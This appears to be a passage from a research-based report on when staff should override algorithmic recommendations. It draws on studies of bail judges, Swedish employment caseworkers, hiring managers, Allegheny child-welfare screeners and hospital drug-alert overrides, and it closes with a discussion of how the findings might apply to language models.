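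A recommendation can also change who gets blamed. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who already had an algorithm's prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, the state kept the same risk calculation but began recommending that judges not require money for release if the predicted risk was low or moderate.

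Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 50 percent. Some of that increase occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, she finds that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges could already see that these people were low risk, so the recommendation gave them little new information.

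Albright argues that a judge who releases someone on a recommendation can share the blame if the release goes wrong. This explanation fits the results, but she did not measure blame directly. Judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of how lenient the state wanted them to be. Either way, people can follow a recommendation without believing it contains new information.

### The override rate to expect

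An institution can work out roughly how many overrides it should see if staff are catching errors:

override rate = (share of outputs wrong × share of wrong outputs overridden) + (share of outputs right × share of right outputs overridden)

If 10 percent of an AI's outputs are wrong and staff catch half of those errors, the override rate should be at least 5 percent. If staff also mistakenly override 2 percent of the correct outputs, the rate rises to 6.8 percent. A high rate does not prove good judgement, as doctors show by overriding more than 90 percent of some drug warnings.

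The same calculation gives an upper limit on how many errors Polish counsellors could have caught by changing profiles, on the generous assumption that every change corrected a wrong profile.

| Share of profiles that were wrong | Most that counsellors can have caught, at an override rate of 0.58% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 3% |

Counsellors could have caught half of the wrong profiles only if the algorithm was wrong no more than 1.2 percent of the time. Nobody has published a reliable error rate, but other evidence makes such accuracy hard to believe. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool failed basic methodological standards. Its data on unemployed people were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis.

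Counsellors may have prevented other errors by choosing answers that produced the profile they wanted. The table omits these cases because the records do not identify them. An institution that wants to use its override rate to measure how attentive staff are therefore needs to check whether they are working around the system instead of overriding it.

### When a low rate is right

Managers can fairly reply that staff should not override a system just to show they are paying attention. If a system is right 99.5 percent of the time and staff catch half of its errors, they will correctly override only 0.25 percent of its outputs. The Polish override rate is more than twice that. A rate below 1 percent does not by itself show that staff are passive.

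A low override rate can also be right when the system makes many mistakes, if staff cannot tell which outputs are wrong. A caseworker who has only the information the system has can do no better than override at random, so she should usually override nothing. But people whose benefits the system wrongly stops still lose money they are owed, and the office cannot honestly describe her review as a safeguard. The office needs to give her more information or improve the system.

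This second defence is weak for the Polish job centres. Counsellors met the people they profiled and could learn facts that had no place on the form, such as homelessness, but they had only a few minutes to learn them and little encouragement to act on them. UnitedHealth's coordinators also work directly with patients and nursing homes, so they should often know something the projection leaves out.

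### Planted-error tests

An institution can tell a good system from passive staff by deliberately giving staff some wrong outputs and counting how many they override. Airport security uses a version of this. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags, and the screener learns afterwards whether she spotted a fake.

A benefits office could test its staff with closed cases in which it has firmly established the right answer. It would make the system's output wrong in some of them, leave evidence of the error in the file, and mix them into the ordinary queue. It should also include cases with correct outputs, because otherwise an employee who overrode everything would get a perfect score. None of the test decisions should reach a real claimant.

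The test and the ordinary override rate together give a rough upper limit on how often the system is wrong. Suppose two offices each override 1 percent of outputs, and real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones. If staff in the first office catch half of the planted errors, at most 2 percent of the outputs there can be wrong, since a higher share would have produced more overrides. In the second office, where staff catch only 5 percent of the planted errors, up to 20 percent of the outputs could be wrong.

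The office can also investigate why staff miss errors by giving some staff the same files without the system's output. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the possible results.

| Found the right answer without seeing the output | Overrode the wrong output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | Staff are checking properly |
| 80% | 30% | Automation bias, or reluctance to override |
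| 30% | 30% | Staff lack the time, skill or information to find the error |

In the second row, staff may believe the system, or they may know it is wrong and keep quiet. The office could tell which is true by asking staff for a confidential opinion on each case as well as a formal decision. If their private opinions are right but their decisions are wrong, training them to be more sceptical will not help much. The office should instead look at its paperwork, its targets and what has happened to people who disagreed with the system.

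The precision of the result depends on the number of planted errors. If staff catch 30 out of 60, their long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 63 percent. Fewer planted errors are needed to detect a very low catch rate. If staff catch none of 20, their long-run rate is probably below 14 percent. The results can be used to assess an office, but few employees will see enough planted errors to be scored fairly as individuals.

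Planted errors can also make staff look better at catching mistakes than they are. An obvious fake is easier to find than a subtle real mistake, and frequent tests make errors more common, which may keep staff unusually alert. The office should therefore copy the kinds of errors it has found in appeals and audits, and plant them sparingly. It should tell staff that it runs tests, but not when, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. Otherwise staff may start overriding anything that looks like a test, and their mistakes would harm real claimants.

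## Field studies of whether staff overrides were right

Most real cases, unlike planted errors, have no known right answer. If the AI recommends letting a man look for work alone and a caseworker sends him on a training course instead, nobody learns whether he would have found a job without the course. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They see an outcome only for the option that staff chose, so they cannot check the rejected option directly.

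Some mistaken overrides are harder to detect than others. If a bail judge releases a defendant whom an algorithm recommended detaining, the court finds out whether he turns up for trial. But if she detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, the court can't find out whether he would have turned up.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

One shortcut is to judge the algorithm only on defendants whom it would have released and judges did release. But the judges chose those people partly on information the algorithm didn't have, so they may be safer or riskier than the ones who stayed in jail. Another shortcut is to assume first that everyone in detention would have behaved well if released, and then that everyone would have behaved badly. Angelova and colleagues tried this in their study of bail judges and found that between 0 and 98 percent of the judges could have been doing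 worse than the algorithm.

Random assignment gives a much narrower answer. If cases are assigned to judges by chance, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Researchers can then use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants detained by strict judges would have done if released.

1. Take only the defendants with risk scores low enough for the algorithm to release them.
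2. Calculate what share of this group each judge released, and how many of those people then missed court or were rearrested.
3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases the whole group. If misconduct is 12 percent for judges who release 80 percent of the group and 13 percent for those who release 90 percent, the line reaches 14 percent at full release. That is an estimate of what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone.
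4. Compare this estimate with the results of judges who released the same share of all their defendants as the algorithm would have.

The researchers repeat this for different cut-off scores to compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. The method works only if the assignment is close to random, the line continues in roughly the same direction, and judges affect misconduct only through their decisions. Because it produces averages, it can show that a judge's overrides tend to do harm, but not whether she was right about a particular defendant.

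### Overrides usually made the choices worse

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied this method to 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's Public Employment Service in 2022. Jobseekers booked a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they would get, so assignment was close to random. An algorithm used 26 facts about each jobseeker to predict whether they would soon find work, then recommended that they either search alone or join a programme. The programme was either job coaching from a private company or something more intensive, such as training. The caseworker saw the recommendation but not the score behind it.

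Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone into job coaching and had to record a reason for taking someone out of it, but they could make other changes freely. They departed from 9 percent of the recommendations to search alone and 54 percent of those for a programme. Some of the departures from programme recommendations may not be real overrides, because the study often had to infer the decision from whether the person started a programme within three months.

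The agency wanted to give programmes to the people least likely to find work without them, so a higher employment rate among the people left to search alone meant better choices. Among those the caseworkers left to search alone, the rate of full-time employment within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm would have achieved by leaving the same share of people to search alone. Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

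By the agency's own account, the algorithm classified only 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. Caseworkers did about half a point better than chance. (One sentence in the paper gives this as half a point worse, but its table and other figures indicate a gain.) In April 2023 the agency introduced a more accurate algorithm and dropped the committee, so the results describe the old arrangement.

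Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and nearly 38,000 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, the judges increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69 percent did no better than they would have by choosing at random. The second estimate is much less certain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 97 percent.

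The researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, since a judge might reasonably care more about preventing violence than about missed court dates. With this weighting, 91 percent of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), an older study without random assignment, found a similar pattern at 15 firms recruiting for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and people hired with its help stayed in the job about 25% longer. Managers could still hire whom they liked. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a better-rated one was not hired.

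Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When the exception rate was about 10 percentage points higher, job stays were 6 to 7 percent shorter, or about a week for the typical worker, who stayed 99 days. Exceptions showed no clear link with output per hour at the firms that measured it, so the managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output.

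Selective labels are a problem in hiring too, since nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this by studying passed-over applicants whom firms hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for red ones stayed 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired first, and yellow applicants passed over for red ones stayed 12 percent longer. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed 4 percent longer than the yellow applicants hired first, but that difference could be due to chance.

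The hiring evidence is still weaker than the Swedish and bail evidence. The data show who started work but not who received an offer, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. But the result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires, when this was less likely.

### When staff and the algorithm want different things

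Some overrides that look like mistakes may come from a different aim. Sweden's employment service tries both to help the people at greatest risk of long unemployment and to get more people into work overall, and these goals can conflict. Suppose Anna and Erik are candidates for one place on a programme. It would raise Anna's chance of finding work from 20 to 25 percent and Erik's from 50 to 70 percent. Anna needs the help more, but Erik would gain more from it. The algorithm predicts only how people will do without help, so it gives the place to Anna. A caseworker who chooses Erik lowers her score on the 1.3-point measure, even though she has done more for employment.

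The reasons caseworkers recorded for taking people out of job coaching suggest that differing aims explain part of the gap. The table shows how often each group found full-time work within six months.

| Recorded reason for letting the person search alone | Share in full-time work within six months |
|---|---|
| Already working a little, or about to start a job | 79% |
| Likely to find work | 62% |
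| *Estimate for all jobseekers if everyone searched alone* | *56%* |
| Already getting help from a body funded by employers and unions | 39% |
| Sits on a company's board | 38% |
| Declined the programme | 24% |

When caseworkers said they were making a prediction, they did better than the average. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction is unlikely to be the only reason caseworkers did worse than the algorithm. The comparison is rough because people recommended for coaching had usually been out of work for at least six months and so differed from the average jobseeker.

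The groups in the bottom three rows did badly, but this doesn't show that caseworkers misjudged them. Board members and people with help from elsewhere were normally ineligible for the programme, so in those cases the caseworker was applying a rule. When people declined, however, the caseworker could have insisted but chose to respect their wishes. Fewer than a quarter of those who declined had full-time work six months later.

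Even allowing for differing aims, the caseworkers' overrides were not a success. If caseworkers had been choosing the people with most to gain, jobseekers who happened to get one who overrode often should have been more likely to find work. Instead, having a caseworker who overrode at the average rate, rather than one who never did, reduced full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months the effect was smaller and could have been zero. Long training courses may take more than a year to help people find work, so the study could have missed some of the benefit.

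Caseworkers also changed who received help. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16 percent of immigrants and 7 percent of people born in Sweden, a wider gap than the difference in their job prospects justified. After the caseworkers' decisions, the figures were 15 and 13 percent. Caseworkers closed most of the gap by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes, and overrides were associated with slightly lower employment in that group. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much the agency values equal access.

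This defence is weaker for the bail judges, because they were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct. The judges who predicted misconduct best also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

### The few who beat the algorithm

About 10 percent of the bail judges did better than the algorithm, and this was more than luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after correcting for statistical noise. The judges most likely to be skilled reduced misconduct by about 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the rest increased it by about 3.5.

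The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike in its data. They differed in how they used private information. Judges in this court usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what each judge had known.

The less skilled judges were more likely to detain people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were also more likely to release people when court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to someone's safety, which was a better predictor. They were 10 percentage points more likely to demand money for release, even though the report contained nothing about what the defendant could afford. The skilled judges more often imposed drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or a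 ban on contacting the victim. This fits their survey answers about giving weight to health, addiction and money, but only 28 judges took part.

Years of experience did not predict which judges were skilled, so the court could not have found its best judges by seniority. A law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict skill either. The only characteristic that did was a background in policing, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group.

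The better Swedish caseworkers also had about the same experience and pay as their colleagues. Unlike the skilled judges, they overrode less often than the others. After six months, 43 percent of their jobseekers were in full-time work, compared with 38 percent of their colleagues' jobseekers. That comparison is partly circular because the study used many of the same job outcomes to decide which caseworkers were better.

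### When the score on the screen was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what staff do when an algorithm's output is wrong. The county's hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has scored each report from 1 to 20, using the county's records about the family. If the tool put a child in the highest band for risk of removal from home, a worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

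For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that they would investigate were about 70 percent higher than for similar reports that correctly received the same score.

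The workers could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history themselves. They were less successful when the fault changed the approval rule as well as the number. If it removed a flag that should have required a supervisor's approval, the odds of an investigation fell by about 20 percent.

The finding is weaker because the fault was not random. It affected some kinds of family more than others, and those cases may have been more serious than their correct scores indicated. If so, workers might have investigated them more often whatever score the screen showed. Most of the errors were also small, so the study provides little evidence about how staff would respond to a very wrong score.

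The Allegheny and bail results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether overrides were more common when the score was wrong, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether overrides improved outcomes overall. Staff can override wrong scores more often than right ones and still not improve outcomes overall, like the caseworker in the earlier benefits example, whose hunch was informative but not reliable enough to act on every time.

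There is some evidence that decisions in Allegheny improved overall after the tool was introduced. The share of investigated families who went on to receive services rose from 14 to 17 percent. But this before-and-after comparison doesn't show whether staff were right to override the tool, and it leaves out reports that nobody investigated.

Fogliato and colleagues also found that workers' decisions produced much smaller racial and income gaps than following the tool alone would have. The gaps were about the same as before the county had the tool, so the workers seem to have kept the tool from widening them.

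### Why staff judgement helped in some places

The most encouraging case is a randomised trial of college advising at Georgia State University, although it was not strictly a study of overrides. In the trial, which began in 2016, 520 students got specially trained advisers, early warnings from an algorithm and regular reviews of their degree plans, while 517 got ordinary advising. Schechtman and colleagues report that after four years the first group had grades 0.16 points higher on average and six more course credits. After six years their graduation rate was 7 percent higher.

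The trial cannot show how much the advisers' own judgement contributed, because it tested the whole package. The algorithm's past predictions were also unavailable, so nobody can tell when an adviser went against them. Of the eleven institutions that took part, only Georgia State had significant gains. Software and a set of rules were evidently not enough, and good local advisers may partly explain the difference.

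Private information helps explain the contrast with the bail court. The advisers held 5,269 meetings, about ten per student, while the judges usually decided before speaking to the defendant. But Swedish caseworkers talked to every jobseeker, and most caseworkers still did worse than the algorithm. Much of what they learned concerned eligibility or the jobseeker's wishes, which could justify changing the decision without being much help in predicting who would find work.

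Staff also need to learn how their decisions turned out. An adviser who suggested career counselling would often see the same student the following term. In Sweden, however, a local office took over once a jobseeker joined a programme, and people who searched alone got a randomly chosen caseworker at their next meeting. The hiring managers did not usually supervise the people they hired. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who later missed court or committed a crime. It is plausible that feedback would help, but none of these studies gave it to some staff and withheld it from others, so they cannot show how much.

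A shared aim makes overrides easier to judge but does not improve them. The bail judges had the clearest goal of any of these groups and some of the worst results. The Swedish agency had two goals, and its caseworkers could not know which to serve when the two conflicted. Clearer instructions might have prevented some overrides there, but would not have taught caseworkers to recognise who would benefit from a programme.

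Skill may matter most, because the bail study found large differences among judges with the same information and goal. An institution therefore shouldn't assume that its staff resemble either the average judge or the best ones. Five studies in such different workplaces can suggest which conditions matter, but they can't separate their effects.

### Whether the results apply to language models

None of these studies tested staff overriding a large language model. Most of the algorithms turned a fixed list of facts into a score or rating. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review AI in criminal courts and find that most of the risk tools in use still rely on older statistical methods and a few facts, such as age and criminal history. Given one defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court and another who does not, typical pretrial tools give the first a higher score 64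 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A more accurate system leaves less room for useful overrides, as two of the studies show. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a stronger machine learning algorithm, the share who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 percent. In Sweden, the agency had weakened its own algorithm by adding cut-offs based on how long someone had been unemployed. Without those cut-offs, only 5 percent of caseworkers would have beaten it, instead of 20 percent. If a language model predicts better than these tools did, even fewer employees will improve on it.

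Language models can also read case notes, which lets them use some information that only staff could use before, such as a Swedish caseworker's note that someone was about to start a job. A scoring tool can use a fact like that only if its form has a field for it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that machine learning brings its largest gains with complex material such as text and audio. Staff would still know things nobody had written down, so their useful overrides would probably depend more on recent conversations and less on the file.

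A language model's errors may be harder to notice than a wrong score in some cases and easier in others. Allegheny's workers saw a bare number that did not fit the call they had just heard. A language model can also give reasons for its recommendation, and a worker who reads a fluent reason might drop her doubts. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased over-reliance. But a language model may attribute to a claimant a statement that appears nowhere in her file. A caseworker can catch that error by opening the file, without any special skill at prediction.

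The findings about people are more likely than the exact percentages to hold when the advice comes from a language model. Judges who gave too much weight to a missing phone number could make the same mistake. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison between staff and the system working alone to find out. They can recalculate any old score from a fixed formula, but a language model may answer differently after an update or a small change in wording, so the institution would have to keep each original recommendation.

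## Warnings that staff override by habit

Polish job counsellors almost never contradicted their algorithm, but hospital doctors override most of the warnings from their prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the patient's record and interrupts her if it finds a problem such as a recorded allergy or another drug that could interact badly. Most of this software applies fixed rules rather than machine learning. It is a decision aid, because the doctor can usually dismiss the warning and go ahead.

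### Why a high override rate can be right

Suppose doctors enter 1,000 drug orders, 10 of them harmful, and the software flags 90 percent of the harmful orders and 10 percent of the safe ones.

- Harmful orders flagged: 90% of 10 = 9
- Safe orders flagged: 10% of 990 = 99
- Total warnings: 108

A high override rate does not by itself show whether staff are careful. If nine of 108 warnings flagged harmful orders and the other 99 were false, doctors who overrode only the false ones would override 92 percent of the warnings and stop all nine harmful orders. Doctors who overrode 92 percent of the warnings at random would let through about eight of the nine. Doctors who overrode every warning would be right 92 percent of the time, but would let through all nine.

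False warnings outnumber true ones because harmful orders are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 orders are harmful and the software catches nine of them, at least half of its warnings will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than nine of the 990 safe orders, or 0.9 percent.

### Override rates by type of warning

Allergy warnings have some of the highest override rates. Prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9 percent of the 101,492 warnings from 2023 examined in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Fewer than one in ten warnings concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for someone with a recorded reaction to morphine.

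Doctors override fewer warnings when the information is new to them. At the US hospital group Sanford Health, software warned doctors when a patient's genes made a common type of painkiller riskier. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* that doctors overrode 37 percent of 2,361 such warnings. The rate was 4 percent for patients who had never been prescribed these painkillers and 75 percent for those who had been prescribed one within about the previous 13 months. A doctor may reasonably think that a patient who has been taking a drug without trouble can continue, although some of its side effects develop slowly.

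*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) analysed 38,409 warnings about "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) analysed 1,243 prompts about treating high blood pressure in kidney disease. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, and in many of them pharmacists or physicians judged whether overrides were appropriate.

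| Type of warning | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate in older studies |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 99% (2023) | 63–100% |
| Very severe drug interaction | 88% (2019–2021) | 0–95% (all drug interactions) |
| Blood pressure treatment in kidney disease | 60% (published 2025) | Not covered |
| Painkiller and patient's genes | 37% (2020–2024) | Not covered |
| Dose | 82–97% (older studies) | 44–89% |

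The ranges are wide partly because hospitals set up their software differently. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found large differences in warning and override rates even among hospitals whose staff used the pumps' built-in dose limits about equally often. A difference between two hospitals' override rates may therefore reflect their settings more than how their staff respond to warnings.

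### The third of overrides that reviewers rejected

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings from 2009 to 2011 and judged 158 (32 percent) inappropriate. The warnings came from primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant ones. They concerned interactions likely to cause serious injury. Some of the combinations that doctors prescribed anyway could damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

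The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the result does not describe the average doctor. Slight and other researchers later estimated that US prescribers overrode 57.6 million medication warnings in 2014, about 5.5 million of them (just under 10 percent) inappropriately. They estimated that these inappropriate overrides led to roughly 196,600 adverse drug events, or one for every 28.

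Reviewers also use different standards. Slight and colleagues classed some combinations as inappropriate because of the risk they created, whether or not they harmed the patient. In the study of very severe interactions, pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed.

Some overrides are appropriate only if the doctor takes another step to keep the patient safe. In 121 of the overrides that Slight and colleagues judged appropriate, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but according to the records, only 43 of these patients were monitored. The warnings were useful in these cases even though the doctors were right to continue the drug.

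### How habit reaches the warning that matters

Alert fatigue is when people pay less attention to warnings after seeing many that did not matter. It is dangerous because a doctor who has dismissed 99 false warnings may dismiss a real one without noticing the difference. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.5 percent of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 percent of warnings about milder ones. Many of the serious warnings may also have been false, but the similar rates suggest that severity had little influence on prescribers' decisions.

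*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly this kind of habit forms. A reminder at a Singapore hospital campus asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Doctors dismissed 91 percent of 66,049 reminders, most of them in under three seconds. They spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first reminder and 2.4 seconds on their sixtieth. Senior specialists dismissed reminders about as fast as interns.

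The researchers gave each doctor a habit score between 0 and 1, starting at 0 and changing after every reminder:

new score = old score + α × (action − old score)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the reminder and 0 if she acted on it. The parameter α sets how quickly the habit forms. If α is 0.1, her score reaches 0.65 after ten dismissals and 0.88 after twenty. Acting on one reminder then lowers it only to 0.79, and six more dismissals bring it back above 0.88. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, her odds of dismissing the next reminder were 64 to 81 percent higher, depending on α.

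Some quick dismissals were probably sensible. The reminder returned every time a doctor opened the patient's record until somebody answered it, so a doctor who dismissed it quickly may have been putting off a question she had already read. A reminder about a catheter is also less urgent than a warning about a dangerous drug.

Interviews suggest that doctors respond to drug warnings in a similar way. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed twenty junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Many said they recognised a warning from its title, colour or layout and responded before reading the rest. One compared clearing the warnings to "whack-a-mole". Some became more careful after making a mistake, but the habit tended to return.

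A hospital needs to know whether its doctors override warnings because they are overloaded or because they have seen the same warning too often. Removing any large group of warnings should help if doctors are overloaded, but if repetition is the problem, the hospital should start with the warnings that recur most. The two causes can also combine. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* points out that fatigue caused by one type of warning may make doctors less responsive to others.

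### The medicine cabinet at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, used an override on an electronic medicine cabinet and took out the wrong drug. The patient, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, died. The override let Vaught take out drugs that were not on the patient's approved list, without waiting for a pharmacist's check. The cabinet was not AI, and the override did not reject a recommendation.

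Murphey needed a sedative, Versed, for a scan. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another NMBA Accident* (2018) reconstructs what happened from a federal inspection report and news coverage.

1. At 2:47 pm, the order for Versed entered the system, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.
2. Vaught looked for Versed on the patient's list but could not find it. The cabinet searched by generic name, and Versed's generic name is midazolam.
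3. She used the override, typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the screen. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.
4. The cabinet released the vecuronium at 2:59 pm. Vaught injected it and left without monitoring the patient.

The pharmacist had approved the right drug ten minutes before the cabinet released the wrong one. A red box on the screen said that overrides were for urgent orders, but apparently did not say that the drug was only for patients on a ventilator. Prosecutors said Vaught went past at least five warnings, according to KFF Health News' *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry*. The vial's cap also warned that it contained a paralysing agent.

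Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids, and that Murphey's care had required at least 20 overrides in three days. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that a former colleague testified that all of Vanderbilt's nurses faced delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to get around them. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied using overrides widely for this purpose.

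Nurses who need an override to get fluids have little reason to treat one as a sign of danger. But the mistake had other possible causes besides habit. Vaught said she had become "complacent" and that a trainee had distracted her, and she did not read the name on the vial. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The state did not penalise the hospital, although an investigator testified that health officials thought it bore a "heavy burden of responsibility".

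The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient safety organisation, blamed the hospital's systems as well. Its *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) says ISMP had received reports of the same mix-up at other hospitals before and after Murphey's death. One expert told KFF Health News that nurses should never be able to get vecuronium through an override, but intensive care staff may need it urgently when they put a patient on a ventilator. Hospitals have since tried to make the drug harder to take by accident, for instance by keeping it in sealed emergency kits. At least one manufacturer now lets hospitals require five letters in an override search. According to KFF Health News, ISMP's research suggests this would prevent almost all such mix-ups, because few cabinets hold two drugs whose names start with the same five letters.

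### Removing low-value warnings

Removing warnings can make prescribing safer, according to a trial in intensive care units with 9,887 patients. The units switched in random order to software that warned only about the interactions most relevant to intensive care. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors gave 12 to 14 percent fewer high-risk drug combinations after the switch. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the risky combinations they did use.

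A hospital may be able to remove many warnings by changing a few rules. In the study of very severe interactions, one combination of two types of blood thinner produced half the warnings. Some warnings were false because the software checked for interactions over too long a period, so it could presumably flag drugs that the patient was not taking at the same time.

Masud and colleagues suggest that their hospital could safely remove 52 to 70 percent of its allergy warnings, because the patient had already received the drug. The safer target is 52 percent, because in those cases the patient received the drug after staff had recorded the allergy, which suggests that they tolerated it. In the other 18 percent, the patient had received it only before then, and that dose might have caused the reaction. Masud and colleagues also acknowledge that their doctors may override most warnings automatically,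 so a repeat prescription is not firm evidence that the drug is safe.

Removing the full 70 percent would leave about 30,000 warnings a year, and prescribers already override 98.8 percent of those. The override rate would therefore stay almost the same unless they began reading the remaining warnings. The hospital should judge the change as the intensive care trial did, by whether doctors prescribe dangerous drugs less often.

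Removing warnings usually means missing some harmful orders, but it can still prevent more harm. In the earlier example, if doctors heed only 20 percent of the nine true warnings, they stop 1.8 harmful orders on average. If stricter software flags only seven harmful orders but doctors heed 60 percent of those warnings, they stop 4.2. Doctors stop more harmful orders with the stricter software as long as they heed more than about 26 percent of its true warnings.

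### Ranking warnings and blocking the gravest

Slight and colleagues studied software that sorted drug interactions into three levels of severity. It blocked life-threatening combinations until the doctor stopped one of the drugs. For combinations likely to cause serious injury, it let her continue if she gave a reason, and it showed less serious risks without interrupting her. Doctors accepted 40 percent of the middle-level warnings. In an older study of software that warned too readily, doctors accepted only about 11 percent of high-severity interaction warnings. The two studies covered different hospitals, so ranking may not explain the whole difference. Ranking also didn't prevent the 158 inappropriate overrides.

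Blocking an order prevents correct overrides as well as mistaken ones. If the software in the earlier example blocked every order it flagged, it would stop 99 safe orders to prevent nine harmful ones. That would be worthwhile only if a harmful order did more than 11 times as much damage as blocking a safe one. Blocking is easier to justify for a drug combination that almost no patient should receive.

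Poly and colleagues think blocks could reduce inappropriate overrides but advise hospitals to use them carefully. *SimClinician* (2025) summarises earlier research in which blocks disrupted care and often led staff to find unsafe ways round them. It reports that asking doctors to justify an override briefly worked better and reduced inappropriate prescribing. Giving a reason takes time, so a hospital should require one only for warnings that are often right.

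### Learning which warnings to show

Machine learning can produce far fewer warnings than fixed rules do. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested MedGuard, which flags prescriptions that do not match the patient's recorded diagnoses. It flagged 2.3 percent of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57 percent of its recommendations.

Fewer warnings can also mean fewer corrections. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, the MedAware system produced about 100 times fewer warnings than the old rules and over eight times as many prescribing changes, according to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026). The second figure is probably per warning, in which case MedAware prompted roughly 12 times fewer changes in total. Many of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but to confirm this the hospital would need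 to check the prescriptions that MedAware did not flag.

Checking whether a warning system misses problems takes a lot of work. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) describes a system that, in testing, missed no prescriptions needing a pharmacist's intervention. Because two pharmacists had to review every prescription, each test lasted only one to five days and included few prescriptions that needed changing. The authors advise caution about the result.

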